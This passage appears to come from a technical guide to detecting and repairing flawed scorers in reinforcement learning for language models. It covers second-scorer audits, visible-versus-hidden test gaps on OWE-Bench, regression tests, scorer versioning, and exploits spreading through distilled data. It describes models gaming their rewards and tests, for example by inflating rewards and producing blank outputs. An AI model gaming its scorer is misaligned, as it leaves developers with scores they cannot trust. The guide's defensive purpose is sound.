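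The reward alone can't show whether the model is improving. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model's own majority answer served as the reference. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. Running a second scorer on a random sample of outputs would reveal such a gap. A sample of 400 outputs is enough to estimate the two scorers' disagreement rate to within about 5 percentage points.

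The second scorer should work differently from the first, since a copy would share its flaws. It should also play no part in training or in choosing which version of the model to keep, because either use would favor models that exploit its flaws, as with the first scorer.

On OWE-Bench, models scored an average of 18 points higher on the test cases they could see than on the hidden ones. Gemini 4 Argon's gap was 35 points, and scoring only the visible cases would have moved it from eighth place to fifth. A gap can also come from differences between the two sets of cases, so it doesn't prove an exploit. It averaged 10.6 points on tasks where the visible and hidden cases came from the same source and 23.8 where they differed by design. A gap that grows during training is better evidence of an exploit than a large one at the start.

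### After someone finds a flaw

The first step is to save the input that exposed the flaw, ideally in its smallest form, along with the score it should have received. This becomes a regression test that runs every time the scorer changes. A similar but correct output should be saved with it, so that a later programmer can't pass the test by making the scorer reject everything. For the toy scorer, the saved pair might be "10, NaN, 40" and "10, 20, 40".

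A repaired scorer needs a new version number because its scores are no longer comparable with the old ones. Changing a baseline also makes scores incomparable. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a kernel was twice as fast as last quarter's software but is only 1.4 times as fast as the software that replaced it, so they store each baseline with its task. Cole and colleagues gave their scoring rules a version name and dated each set of grades. In a study of whether web search helps agents, they left out some later corrections because one of the new checks had run only on the trials with search. Applying it would have made the comparison unfair.

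Organizers can rescore old entries only if they kept the outputs. They should publish both the old and new scores and the reason for the change, as Cole and colleagues did for the eight trials they set to zero.

Whether to retrain a model depends on whether it learned the exploit. Developers can search the saved training outputs for the trigger and count how often it earned a reward. If the trigger was rare and didn't become more common, and the gap between the two scorers' results didn't grow, retraining is probably unnecessary. In Zhang's experiment with weak tests, for example, the flaw inflated the reward but did the model little harm.

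If the exploit did spread, training the same model further with a repaired scorer may not work. If 99 percent of its outputs are now blank, a group of eight has only about an 8 percent chance of containing at least one genuine attempt, and the other groups provide no reward to learn from. It is better to resume training with the repaired scorer from a version saved before the exploit began to spread.

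The affected model's outputs also need checking, because developers often train one model on another's answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 1.2 percent of these training examples contained an exploit. Two of the six models trained on them began exploiting the scorer within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Filtering the examples with a correct scorer before training prevented this.
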